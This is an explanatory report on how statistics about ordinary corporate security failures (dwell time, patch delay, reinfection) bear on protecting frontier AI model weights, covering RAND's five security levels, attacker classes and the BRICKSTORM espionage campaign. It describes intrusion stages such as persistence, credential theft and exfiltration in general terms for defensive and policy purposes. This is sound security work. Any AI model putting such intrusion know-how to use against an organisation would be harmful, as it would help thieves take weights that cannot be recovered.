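# What ordinary corporate security failure rates suggest about protecting frontier AI model weights

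## Model weights, intrusions and the sources of security statistics

Model weights are the learned numbers that encode what an AI model can do. To train a model, a company runs large amounts of text and other data through it and adjusts these numbers a little at a time to improve its outputs. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models, mostly keep their weights secret and sell access to the models over the internet.

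A stolen copy would get around that arrangement. As of December 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. There is therefore no public record of thefts from which to estimate the odds. But published figures on how ordinary organisations cope with intruders go back nearly two decades. The three most directly relevant measure how long intruders go unnoticed, how often they return after removal, and how slowly organisations fix flaws they already know about.

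### What a thief would get

The size of a set of weights is the number of parameters (learned numbers) multiplied by the space each takes up. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 for free in July 2026. Its *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters in a four-bit format. Four bits are half a byte, so the weights should fill about 1.4 terabytes. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of the published files as 1.56 terabytes; the difference is probably scaling factors and a minority of parameters stored in a more precise format. At sixteen bits per parameter, the same model would fill 5.6 terabytes.

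Files of this size are awkward but not hard to smuggle out. A portable drive can hold Kimi K3, and a connection that carries one gigabit per second can move it in about three and a half hours. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that has proposed five security levels for model weights, considers their size an advantage for the defender because a large transfer is easier to spot or block. Size helps only if somebody is watching the outgoing traffic.

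Model weights are worth stealing because a model costs far more to train than to run. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. It estimates that running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief avoids the cost of training and of the data collection and research behind it. Besides the weights, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how the numbers connect. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because an engineer can memorize it, many staff need to know it, and an expert might infer it from the weights.

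Kimi K3 gives an idea of how quickly others can sell access to a model once they have its weights. When Willison wrote about the release, seven providers were already selling access through one marketplace, most of them at Moonshot's own price. They had Moonshot's permission to use the weights, and they had the hardware to run the model, which a criminal group might lack.

A competitor with stolen weights could do much the same. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve customers, notes that for many providers the trained model is the entire product. A rival state might want the weights to catch up technologically. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a theft could erase years of technological lead. Others want a model for uses its developer forbids. Many of the safeguards are in the weights themselves, so someone with a copy can remove them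 and share the unrestricted version.

A developer cannot reverse the theft of its model weights. A company can change a stolen password, but stolen weights work without any further contact with the developer's systems, so the developer has nothing to revoke. The thief can also make as many copies as they have storage for, and the weights lose value only as better models arrive. RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, as having already leaked irreversibly. A language model from Meta appeared online in 2023, and the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024. These leaks are consistent with the absence of confirmed thefts, because the files came from people to whom the companies had given access, not from intruders.

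### Where the copies are

A developer cannot put the weights in a vault, because it needs them every day. RAND lists five settings in which they need protection:

- the training run itself
- research on the trained model, such as further training for a special purpose
- internal use by the developer's own staff
- the public service, which customers' software reaches over the internet
- installations that a separate organisation runs on its own premises

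Copies of a model's weights spread most widely when the model is served to the public. Training tends to run on uniform, purpose-built clusters under fairly tight control, as *CloakLM* explains, while serving customers takes rented chips, shared data centres and sites in many regions. The weight files also stay unchanged on the serving machines through millions of requests. Customers expect the service to be up at all hours, which limits how far a developer can cut those machines off from the network.

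A thief needs only one copy of the weights and can take the least protected one. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as a route of attack. A company's machines can therefore look secure on average even when a neglected machine holds a copy of the weights.

### The course of an intrusion

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an attacker do something the owner did not intend. Attackers exploit a vulnerability when they use it. A patch is the software maker's fix, which protects customers only once they install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can exploit before the maker knows of it or has fixed it, so customers have no patch to install.

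The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalog of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), which are flaws that attackers are known to have used. The catalog held 1,526 entries in February 2026, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. An entry records when exploitation was established, but not whether the attacks have since stopped.

Endpoint monitoring is software that records what programs do on laptops and servers and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. An edge device is a firewall, VPN gateway, router or similar appliance at the border of a network. Edge devices are exposed to the internet, and many cannot run monitoring software.

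In a hypothetical case, the maker of a VPN gateway, the device staff use to connect from outside, releases a patch for a flaw on 2 March. On 5 March, a routine scan at an AI developer finds the flaw on the developer's gateway, and the security team schedules the update for 26 March. On 13 March, an intruder exploits the flaw and gets in.

A flaw in an edge device is only one way to gain first access. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, also describes intruders who phone an IT help desk and talk someone into resetting a login, and others who take over access from a criminal group already inside.

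The intruder now wants persistence, meaning a way back that does not depend on the original flaw. It might be a hidden program (a backdoor), a new account, or a real employee's stolen credentials. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant vice president Kutscher (2026) describes backdoors on edge devices that routinely survive both reboots and standard clean-up. So the patch that the developer installs on 26 March closes the original flaw but does not remove the intruder.

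Over the following weeks, the intruder moves between systems, collecting passwords and permissions until one set gives access to a server that holds weights. Capable intruders do this with the administrators' own tools, which makes them hard to distinguish from staff. Mandiant has also seen attackers copy whole virtual disks from the storage layer, which lets them take a server's data without logging in to it.

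On 10 April the intruder copies the weights out of the network, which is called exfiltration. Verizon would class the case as an incident once the intruder compromised a system, but as a breach only after someone confirmed that data had reached an outsider.

The developer detects the intrusion on 4 May. It may notice by itself or hear from an outside party. In other kinds of attack the victim may receive a ransom demand, but a thief who means to use stolen weights quietly will not send one. By 9 May the security team has closed the compromised accounts it knows about, rebuilt the affected machines and declared the intruder gone. Mandiant warns that companies commonly keep activity logs for only 90 days, and some intruders wipe the logs as they go, so the team may never learn how the intrusion began or how far it spread. Here the team missed a backdoor on the gateway, and the intruder returns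 on 25 June.

| Measure | Starting event | Closing event | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch delay | Release of the fix, or detection of the flaw on the customer's network | Installation of the fix | 24 days from release, 21 from detection |
| Dwell time | First access | Detection of the intrusion | 52 days |
| Reinfection | Removal of the intruder | Renewed compromise, if there is one | Yes, 47 days after removal |

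The intruder took the weights on 10 April, 24 days before anybody noticed, and none of the three measures starts or ends with that event. Dwell time comes closest because it measures how long an intruder can work undisturbed, but its length does not establish whether a theft occurred.

Attackers can also steal weights in other ways. RAND lists 38 routes of attack in nine groups, including bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate and walking into the building. Even for software flaws, patch delay is informative mainly when a patch exists. If the intruder had used a zero-day, the developer's update schedule would have made no difference to the break-in.

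### Who collects the figures, and what they sell

The 2026 edition of Mandiant's report draws on the company's own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025, which took more than 500,000 hours and covered more than 16 industries. Technology companies were the largest group of targets, at 17%, according to Kutscher. Organisations typically hire a firm like Mandiant when they find or suspect an intrusion, so its cases are intrusions that someone noticed and thought serious enough to need outside help.

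Verizon, the American telecommunications company, combines its own cases with data from almost a hundred contributors, including large incident-response companies, small forensic firms, police forces and cyber insurers. The 2026 edition of its report covers more than 31,000 incidents at organisations in 145 countries, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed breaches. Verizon tells contributors to leave out anything that might identify a victim. Anthropic is listed as a contributor, but readers cannot pick out AI developers from the published totals. Verizon calls the data a "sample of convenience" and does not claim that the findings represent all breaches.

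The figures on patching come from Qualys, Tenable and similar firms, which sell tools that scan customers' machines for known flaws. When a flaw appears in one scan but not in a later one, analysts can roughly date the fix. Verizon combined such records from more than 13,000 organisations, and separately analysed over a billion detection records from Qualys. Unlike the case files, which come from forensic investigations of organisations whose defences failed, scan records cover customers whether or not anybody has attacked them. However, they cover only organisations that pay for scanning, and only the machines that those organisations choose to scan.

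Nearly all publishers of security statistics also sell security products or services. Mandiant offers investigations and mock attacks, and it advises readers to adopt Google's own security framework for AI. Verizon does paid forensic work. Tenable's *key findings from the verizon dbir 2026* moves within three bullet points from slow patching to the merits of "exposure management", a kind of product that Tenable sells. All of these companies benefit when customers are worried. Their numbers are still worth using, because hardly anyone else has access to the raw data and a billion scan records are difficult to slant. Commercial interest is more likely to affect which figures the companies put in headlines and how they define them, so the definitions deserve closer reading than the headlines.

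Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to the Verizon report, warns against the common mistake of reading the share of breaches that involved ransomware as a company's chance of suffering a ransomware attack. The data include only breaches that somebody noticed and that reached a contributor to the report. He advises taking the figure for a company's own sector as a baseline and adjusting it up or down on evidence. The best evidence is the company's own history, the results of mock attacks, whether it has the controls whose absence let intruders into other organisations, and how well it detects attacks.

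An AI developer's security team could follow that advice now. Outsiders mostly cannot, because the evidence for the adjustment is private, and RAND accepts that a developer could not responsibly publish some of it. Outsiders have only the baseline and their judgement about whether it applies. Statisticians call this the reference class problem, where the reference class is the group of past cases whose failure rate is used to estimate the chance of failure in a new one. Frontier developers are few, and some of their differences from the average company make a security failure less likely while others make it more likely. They have money and skilled staff that most firms lack, but they also hold an asset that the most capable states have reason to want. In Verizon's data on finance, healthcare and manufacturing, by contrast, the motive in the great majority of breaches was money.

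## The five proposed security levels for model weights

RAND's security levels offer a way to apply evidence about ordinary companies to AI developers, because the estimates behind them assume the victim is an ordinary company. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) proposed the levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*. They estimated how likely attackers of different strengths would be to succeed against an average technology company, then worked out which defences would stop each kind of attacker.

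### Attackers and their routes

Because there were no confirmed thefts to study, the team relied heavily on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security posts, and another four had previously worked at such companies. The others were national security officials, security industry specialists and two experts on insider threats. More than half of the panel therefore had inside experience of AI developers, and their present or former employers would have to pay for any defences they recommended.

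Nevo and colleagues included a route of attack in their list of 38 if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. Fifteen of the routes are conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, abusing credentials, and defeating or bypassing access controls. The other 23 cover attacks on AI software and models, eavesdropping, isolated networks, physical intrusion, suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of staff. Patch delay directly affects only one of the 38, the exploitation of flaws that already have a patch, but Nevo and colleagues warn that in most cases a single open route can be enough to compromise an organisation.

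They sort attacks into five classes of operational capacity.

| Class | Typical operation | People and time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic attack | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten professionals, several months; an insider has fewer resources but more access | $1 million |
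| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state service | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion |

The classes describe operations, so one organisation can appear in several of them. A capable hacker group's casual attack is OC2, while its months-long effort against a single target is OC3. Nevo and colleagues estimate that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. An OC4 operation has ten times the budget of an OC3 operation, but the bigger difference is the advantages of being a state, such as legal cover, access to communications networks, and agents who can target people and buildings as well as computers.

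Criminals after money, who cause most breaches in industries such as finance and healthcare, belong in OC1 to OC3. Statistics on those breaches are little help in predicting how a company would fare against OC4, and almost no help for OC5.

### The feasibility scores

The study gives every route a score from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. Four of the 38 rows show the pattern:

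| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws for which a patch exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Side-channel attacks, such as reading a machine's stray radio emissions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An attack succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. Breaking into a random laptop with no useful permissions does not count. The score also considers whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk, and it applies to the most capable actor in the class.

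The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with only the security tools that everyone has, which Nevo and colleagues equate with their SL1 checklist, so they can be compared with corporate statistics. A 3 for amateurs who exploit old flaws implies that ordinary technology companies leave such flaws open often enough for someone with $1,000 to make progress about half the time. Scan records from ordinary companies are evidence of how often these flaws are left open. The comparison is imperfect because a score is the chance of success for an attacker who tries, while a scan record shows only that the flaw was there.

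Comparing the first two rows also shows whom faster patching would stop. An amateur's highest score is 3, on only three routes: old flaws, exposed credentials and social engineering (tricking staff). Prompt patching closes the first of these. A crime syndicate, by contrast, scores 4 with either an old flaw or a zero-day, and a state operation scores 5 with either. If the scores are roughly right, patch statistics are informative about security against OC1 and OC2 but are of very little use for judging security against states.

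The scores are rough estimates, because most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attack routes, and each published score is what the team calls a conceptual "center of mass" of their opinions, not a calculated average. The experts agreed more on topics with more public evidence. They agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about state attackers, and more about conventional hacking than about physical intrusion, suppliers or espionage.

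Nevo and colleagues think the scores are more likely to understate the threat than overstate it. Many of their national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The scores also date from 2024. In a later policy proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources, so the amateur's score of 1 for zero-days is probably the most outdated.

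### From SL1 to SL5

The scores determined much of what each level contains. A defence against an attack route usually belongs to the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that route. Side-channel attacks first score above 1 at OC4, so shielding against radio emissions first appears at SL4. Bribery rises from 1 at OC2 to 4 at OC3, and an insider-threat programme appears at SL3. The team then adjusted the lists of controls in several rounds with the experts. Every level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

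| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the controls it adds | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multi-factor login, commercial monitoring software, access logs | None specified |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunists (OC2) | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies across the network, outside security reviews | None specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Interfaces that hinder copying, approval by several people, well-funded mock attacks | Two |
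| SL4 | Most standard state operations (OC4) | Isolated storage, protections built into hardware, vetting of investors | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, formal verification of key hardware | Eight |

SL1 is roughly what a company gets by using modern cloud services sensibly, and RAND considers it adequate against only the most trivial attackers. SL2 consists mostly of familiar good practice, applied everywhere. It does not address insider threats, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks for a system at this level.

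At SL3, protecting weights starts to differ from ordinary good corporate security. Developers at this level assume that an attacker already has a foothold in the network, a zero-day or insider access. They reduce the number of people with access to the weights, and those who keep it work through software that lets them use the model but makes the files hard to copy. Most uses of a model do not require free access to the weights themselves, so the restriction is less disruptive than it might seem.

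At SL4, developers enforce the most important protections in hardware rather than software, including a limit on how fast data can leave. They also adopt confidential computing, in which the processor shields data in use even from the machine's operator. Confidential computing was not ready for production use in mid-2024. SL5 keeps all weights, except the copies that serve customers, on a network with no outside connection. Security also takes priority over keeping the service running, so engineers may not plug in an outside device to diagnose even a serious fault on the isolated network.

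The number of layers doubles from two to four to eight because the attackers have more zero-days and secret techniques at each step. A defender has to assume that some layers will fail. If an attacker has a chance *p* of getting through any one layer, the chance of getting through *n* independent layers is *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 50%, that is 25% for two layers, 6% for four and 0.4% for eight.

Real layers are rarely fully independent, because one administrator may have rights over several of them, or several may run on the same operating system. If the chance that a shared weakness opens every layer at once is *c*, the attacker's total chance is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ. With *c* at 5%, four layers leave the attacker an 11% chance and eight leave 5.4%. Adding more layers can't bring it below 5%. Going from four layers to eight therefore helps much less than it appears to unless the developer also removes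 the weaknesses they share.

The definitions also allow for some failures. An SL4 system can "likely thwart most" standard state operations, so a system that stopped nine out of ten would qualify. That is a modest standard for model weights, because a thief needs to copy them only once. If ten operations each had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the developer would have a 65% chance of losing the weights at least once.

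### Where the experts disagreed

The panel largely agreed on the contents of SL1 and SL2. Some experts wanted slightly more in SL3 and others slightly less. The panel disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 checklist was sufficient against every attacker, including the most capable states, while others maintained that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation.

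The study's scores fit poorly with both extremes. When a route consisted of beating a particular defence, the experts assumed that defence was in place. Their scores for isolated networks therefore put the chance of crossing a real air gap (a complete separation from outside networks) at 20–40% for OC4 and 60–80% for OC5. If top-priority operations usually cross an air gap, the SL3 checklist, which does not require one, is unlikely to stop them. But OC5 scores only 3 for penetrating the physical security of hardware, which means that this defence is still an obstacle and stops such an operation about half the time. These scores summarise the views of the same divided panel, so they cannot settle the argument, but they suggest that most members stood between the two camps.

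The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would slow research or change how colleagues work together. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them is cut to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Nevo and colleagues suggest that better interfaces would ease the conflict by letting more people use a model without being able to copy it.

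The experts agreed more readily on which controls belong on each list than on which contribute most to security. A developer that has put in place, say, four-fifths of the SL4 controls may therefore have most of the benefit of SL4 or very little, and the experts could not have said which. They did overwhelmingly support two recommendations, sound basic infrastructure and confidential computing.

### Work towards SL5 since 2024

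In 2024 Nevo and colleagues wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible." They had avoided measures that would need new research, so the obstacles were development, construction, money, and expertise that probably only governments have. They suggested that the critical measures against the most capable attackers might take around five years to develop and deploy, or until about 2029.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has since taken up the task. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the institute's group of AI developers, data centre operators, chip providers and national security officials. The group aims to let American developers put SL5 in place within three to six months of deciding to. The institute thought that, without such an effort, AI would probably be automating AI research before anyone reached SL5.

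The task force published a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and it concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The design centres on "Weight Enclaves", isolated sections of a network that itself has no outside connection. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers may not program interactively inside it. A hardware cap on outgoing data is meant to prevent the theft of weights even if every other measure fails, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media.

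The buildings would follow American government rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence, with radio shielding, double-door entrances and no wireless devices. Only staff in the highest of five vetting tiers could enter unescorted, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. The draft calls for links between sites to use two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that one maker's mistake does not expose the traffic.

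The draft goes further than RAND's 2024 checklist, which exempted customer-facing copies from complete isolation. RAND also judged that nobody could yet defend an internet-connected model against the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues design for training and internal use, and their network contains nothing that the public can reach. They justify this by their main use case, a developer close to fully automated AI research, which would gain more from using a model internally than from selling access to it. The draft therefore avoids the hardest problem, which is protecting a model that customers can reach over the internet. A developer that also served the same model to customers from ordinary data centres would still have less protected copies outside the enclaves.

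Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet staff well enough without government help. They have not established whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attacks by a state. If the links cannot, all data would have to move on physical drives, which may make training a model across several sites infeasible. Current AI chips also fall short, because commercial suppliers do not design them to resist physical attacks. The draft is only a partial set of requirements, meant to be combined with existing government standards.

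Nevo, who led the 2024 study, wants the American government to take on much of the work. The proposed national "sprint" covers software, hardware, personnel, facilities and support services such as counterintelligence. It would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run finished models. Full-scale data centres would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them in partnership with companies. Nevo argues that companies will not pay for this themselves, because much of the harm from a compromised model would fall on others and a company that spent heavily alone would lose ground to its competitors. As with the task force, the aim is to have the option ready, and the decision to use it could come later.

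*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), extends the framework to the methods and know-how behind a model. It lists 44 routes of attack, six of them new, and defines five "insight" levels on top of the existing levels for weights. The attacker classes stay the same. Insights are harder to protect than a bulky weights file because an important training method may fit into a short conversation. The paper's main remedy is to divide knowledge so that few people hold all of it. A developer could reach SL4 for its weights and still lose the knowledge of how to make the next model, although a thief would need computing power and skilled staff to use it.

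### Whether the checklist shows the outcome

A developer that claims SL3 could mean that it can stop crime syndicates and insiders, or that it has installed the controls on the SL3 list. The formal definition is based on which attackers the system stops. The list is an estimate of the minimum controls needed, and Nevo and colleagues recommend it for finding shortfalls, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. A developer that consistently falls short of the list probably lacks SL3 security, unless it has achieved the same protection by other means. There is much less evidence that installing every control on the list is enough to stop those attackers.

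SL1 is the only level that can be checked against the published scores. An SL1 system is defined as one that will probably stop an amateur. Amateurs score 3 on three routes against an organization that already meets the SL1 checklist. If we take each 3 as a 50% chance and treat the routes as independent, an amateur who tries all three has an 88% chance of making progress on at least one. The amateur must then expand that access, which scores 2, or about 30%, so the chance of completing both steps is 26%. The weights would still have to be found and copied out. On this rough arithmetic, the SL1 checklist meets the definition against a single amateur, but it would not hold for long against the steady stream of them that any company on the internet faces.

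The same check isn't possible at higher levels, because the scores include no estimates for a victim with the full set of SL3 or SL4 controls. In their work on insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compared the experts' ratings of attackers with ratings of the defences, and adjusted the levels where the two did not match. This method is better, but it still relies on opinion.

One item on the SL5 list is protection equivalent to that for top-secret American intelligence. US intelligence agencies work under those rules, and RAND counts several of them among the victims of severe breaches. Their record shows that serious failures can occur even under very demanding requirements, though it does not refute the SL5 list, which contains much more than this one item.

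A more direct test is to hire people to attack the system. The SL3 list already includes testing by an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the code. An OC3 operation costs up to $1 million, so a large developer can pay for a reasonably realistic simulation of one. A private firm cannot simulate OC4 this way because it may not lawfully tap communications networks or blackmail employees. Nevo therefore proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises by the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA, using zero-days and physical intrusion.

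Even those exercises would take years to show that a system is secure. If four independent attempts in a year all failed, the success rate could still be as high as 53% per attempt, at the usual 95% confidence level. Bringing that limit below 10% would take 29 failures in a row, or more than seven years of quarterly exercises, and the system would change during that time. A single success would expose a weakness immediately, so mock attacks are much better at disproving a claimed security level than at confirming it.

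Regulators face the same difficulty. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven American schemes that enforce security rules in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and healthcare. They sketched three for AI, plus a fourth option, self-regulation with government help. Only the scheme based on binding government standards includes independent penetration tests by the government and requirements that partly specify outcomes. The other two, federal procurement rules and industry certification, rely on vulnerability scans, incident reports and periodic outside audits. Mitch and colleagues expect the government scheme to achieve the most security and burden companies the most.

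An audit can more easily confirm that a control exists than that it works on every machine. The checklists require companies to manage software updates from SL1 onwards, with the pace rising from "moderately frequent" to "very frequent" at SL3. Any competent company can write an update policy, but its machines may still lack the updates, and the scan records of ordinary companies are real evidence of whether machines get them. Similarly, a developer that has every control on the list and has never found an intruder can be reassured by this only if it would have detected one.

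## Dwell time: how long intruders go unnoticed

Dwell time, the time from first access to detection, is the nearest thing to public evidence on whether a company would notice a theft in progress. Mandiant has tracked it for well over a decade. Its headline figure is the median, the middle value when the year's cases are ordered from shortest to longest.

### What the clock measures

Investigators often cannot tell when an intruder first got in, so they measure dwell time from the earliest trace they can find. ITWeb's article on Mandiant's 2018 report gives the starting point as the "first evidence of compromise". Dwell time ends when anyone inside or outside the company notices the intrusion. The 2015 figure that Bruneau (2016) quotes in *A Look at the Mandiant M-Trends 2016 Report* covers both organisations that discovered a breach themselves and those that heard about it from someone else.

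Mandiant measures dwell time until the intruder is detected, while IBM describes it as lasting until the threat has also been neutralised. Removal comes after detection, so time to full removal is longer than dwell time by Mandiant's definition. Breakout time is usually much shorter. Brandefense's *breakout time vs dwell time* defines it as the time from the first foothold to the first move onto another system. Time to exfiltration runs from first access until data leaves the network, and it can fall anywhere in between.

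These intervals can differ greatly within one intrusion. *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), by CISA, the NSA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, describes a case that the agencies attribute to hackers working for the Chinese state. On 11 April 2024 the intruders were active on an organisation's web server. The same day they moved to a domain controller, a server that checks logins, and copied its database of accounts. A day later they reached a second domain controller, on the internal network. They kept their access until at least 3 September 2025, 510 days after the first recorded activity.

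Breakout and the first copying of sensitive data each took less than a day. If the organisation had noticed the intruders after two weeks, its dwell time would have looked respectable, but they would already have had the accounts database for 13 days. Similarly, an AI developer that noticed an intruder after two weeks would be too late to prevent the theft if the intruder had copied its weights in the first week.

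### The figures for 2025

The global median dwell time was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in 2024, according to Mandiant. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities to earn money for their government. These workers don't need to break in, because the employer gives them a login.

Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that suspected Chinese state hackers hide on network appliances, lasted 393 days on average. This is a mean, which a few very long cases can pull up, so it isn't strictly comparable with the medians.

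Organisations first detected the intrusion themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in 14%. In 2024, organisations and outsiders each accounted for 43% of cases, which also leaves 14% for the attackers.

Companies that detect intruders themselves do so sooner than companies warned by outsiders. In 2025 they took about nine days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. When the warning came from outside, the median was 25 days, according to a news report on longform.social. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives figures of 10 and 26 days for 2024, and a median of 5 days when attackers announced themselves.

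The overall median rose by three days, even though more companies detected intruders themselves, which is the quicker route, and the medians for both routes fell by a day. The shift in who noticed cannot explain the rise, because on its own it would have lowered the median or left it unchanged. The cases must have changed in ways that the separate medians don't capture. Mandiant found slightly fewer intrusions that ended within a week and more that lasted between one week and six months. Mandiant's explanation, according to Help Net Security, is that some groups use only the tools already on a network, imitate its administrators and delete the traces.

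Mandiant attributes most of the rise to espionage and North Korean workers. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attacking groups it observed in 2025, twice their share a year earlier, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. These are shares of groups, not intrusions, but they are consistent with Mandiant's explanation.

### Why the median fell for years

Fourteen days is still very short by historical standards. Mandiant's *M-Trends* once reported a median dwell time of 416 days, when only 6% of victims had discovered the breach themselves. RSA Conference's *Under a Month! Organizations Are Detecting Threats Faster than Ever Before* dates the 416-day median to 2011 and treats the fall to 24 days by 2020 as an industry milestone. The decline continued until 2023, according to later summaries in Hurley's *Dwell time dips down, but hasty hackers still have the upper hand* (2022)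 and ITWeb's *Global median dwell time declines to just over two weeks* (2023).

| Period | Global median, days | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | Mandiant |
| 2015 | 146 | Bruneau |
| 2016 | 99 | ITWeb |
| October 2016 to September 2017 | 101 | ITWeb |
| 2019 | 56 | IBM |
| 2020 | 24 | RSA Conference |
| October 2020 to December 2021 | 21 | Hurley |
| 2022 | 16 | ITWeb |
| 2023 | 10 | Kutscher |
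| 2024 | 11 | Kutscher |
| 2025 | 14 | Mandiant |

Ransomware spread during these years, so the roughly thirtyfold fall in dwell time probably overstates how much better defenders became at catching intruders. A ransomware crew encrypts the victim's files and demands payment, so it has to make itself known. Its dwell time ends when it finishes its work, even if the victim's monitoring is poor.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an investigator handles seven intrusions in one year and thirteen in a later year. Both years include five intrusions by spies, with the same dwell times, and the only difference is that the later year has six more ransomware cases.

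| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Spies, days until detection | 60, 90, 120, 200, 400 | 60, 90, 120, 200, 400 |
| Ransomware crews, days until detection | 4, 6 | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 |
| Median for spies | 120 | 120 |
| Median for ransomware crews | 5 | 5 |
| Median for all cases | 90 | 6 |

The overall median falls from 90 days to 6, although nobody has become better at detecting either kind of intruder. The 6-day median would badly mislead a company worried about spies.

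Mandiant has acknowledged that announcements by attackers influence the global median, but these announcements cannot account for all of the real decline. In 2024 the median was 10 days for intrusions that companies found themselves and 26 days for those that outsiders reported. The median of a combined group always lies between the medians of its parts, so without any of the announced cases the overall median would have been between 10 and 26 days, still far below 416.

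Ransomware also shortens dwell time when the attackers haven't yet announced themselves. In 2025, victims discovered 41% of ransomware intrusions on their own, perhaps because mass encryption is hard to overlook. Criminals have become faster too. Some groups specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to a second group. Mandiant found that the median time for this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Four years ago, Hurley cited faster attackers as part of the explanation for shorter dwell times.

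Some of the improvement is probably real, since companies now find about half of intrusions themselves, compared with 6% in the early data. It is much less clear that they have become better at finding spies. The median dwell time for espionage in 2025 was 122 days, close to the medians for all intrusions between 2015 and 2017. If most of Mandiant's cases in those years were espionage, as its early emphasis on "advanced attackers" suggests, spies now go unnoticed for almost as long as they did a decade ago.

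### The BRICKSTORM campaign

The intruders who used the BRICKSTORM backdoor chose targets and hiding places that make the campaign especially relevant to AI developers. The security company NVISO traced the backdoor's use against European industries to at least 2022, and Mandiant has investigated a series of American cases since March 2025. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) lists the main victims as law firms, technology companies, outsourcing firms and software-as-a-service (SaaS) providers, which run software for their customers over the internet. CrowdStrike, another security company, found similar targets as well as manufacturers, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On VMware ‘Brickstorm’ Attacks*.

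Yoder and colleagues attribute the intrusions to UNC5221, Mandiant's label for a suspected Chinese group, and to closely related groups. The intruders seem to have targeted law firms for information on American national security and international trade, SaaS providers for access to their customers' data, and technology companies for intellectual property that could help develop new zero-days. An AI developer is a technology company that handles a great deal of customer data, so it would be a target for two of these reasons even if the intruders had no interest in its weights.

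How the group got in is mostly unknown. It used a zero-day in at least one case. In others, Mandiant found early activity on edge devices but couldn't prove how the group had taken them over. The group then installed BRICKSTORM on appliances from several manufacturers. These appliances run variants of Linux or BSD and don't support endpoint monitoring, and companies often leave them out of their inventories and central logs. The group typically worked through one compromised appliance and kept two or more others in reserve. Mandiant's chief technology officer, Charles Carmakal, said on LinkedIn that this choice of targets significantly prolongs dwell time, SecurityWeek reported.

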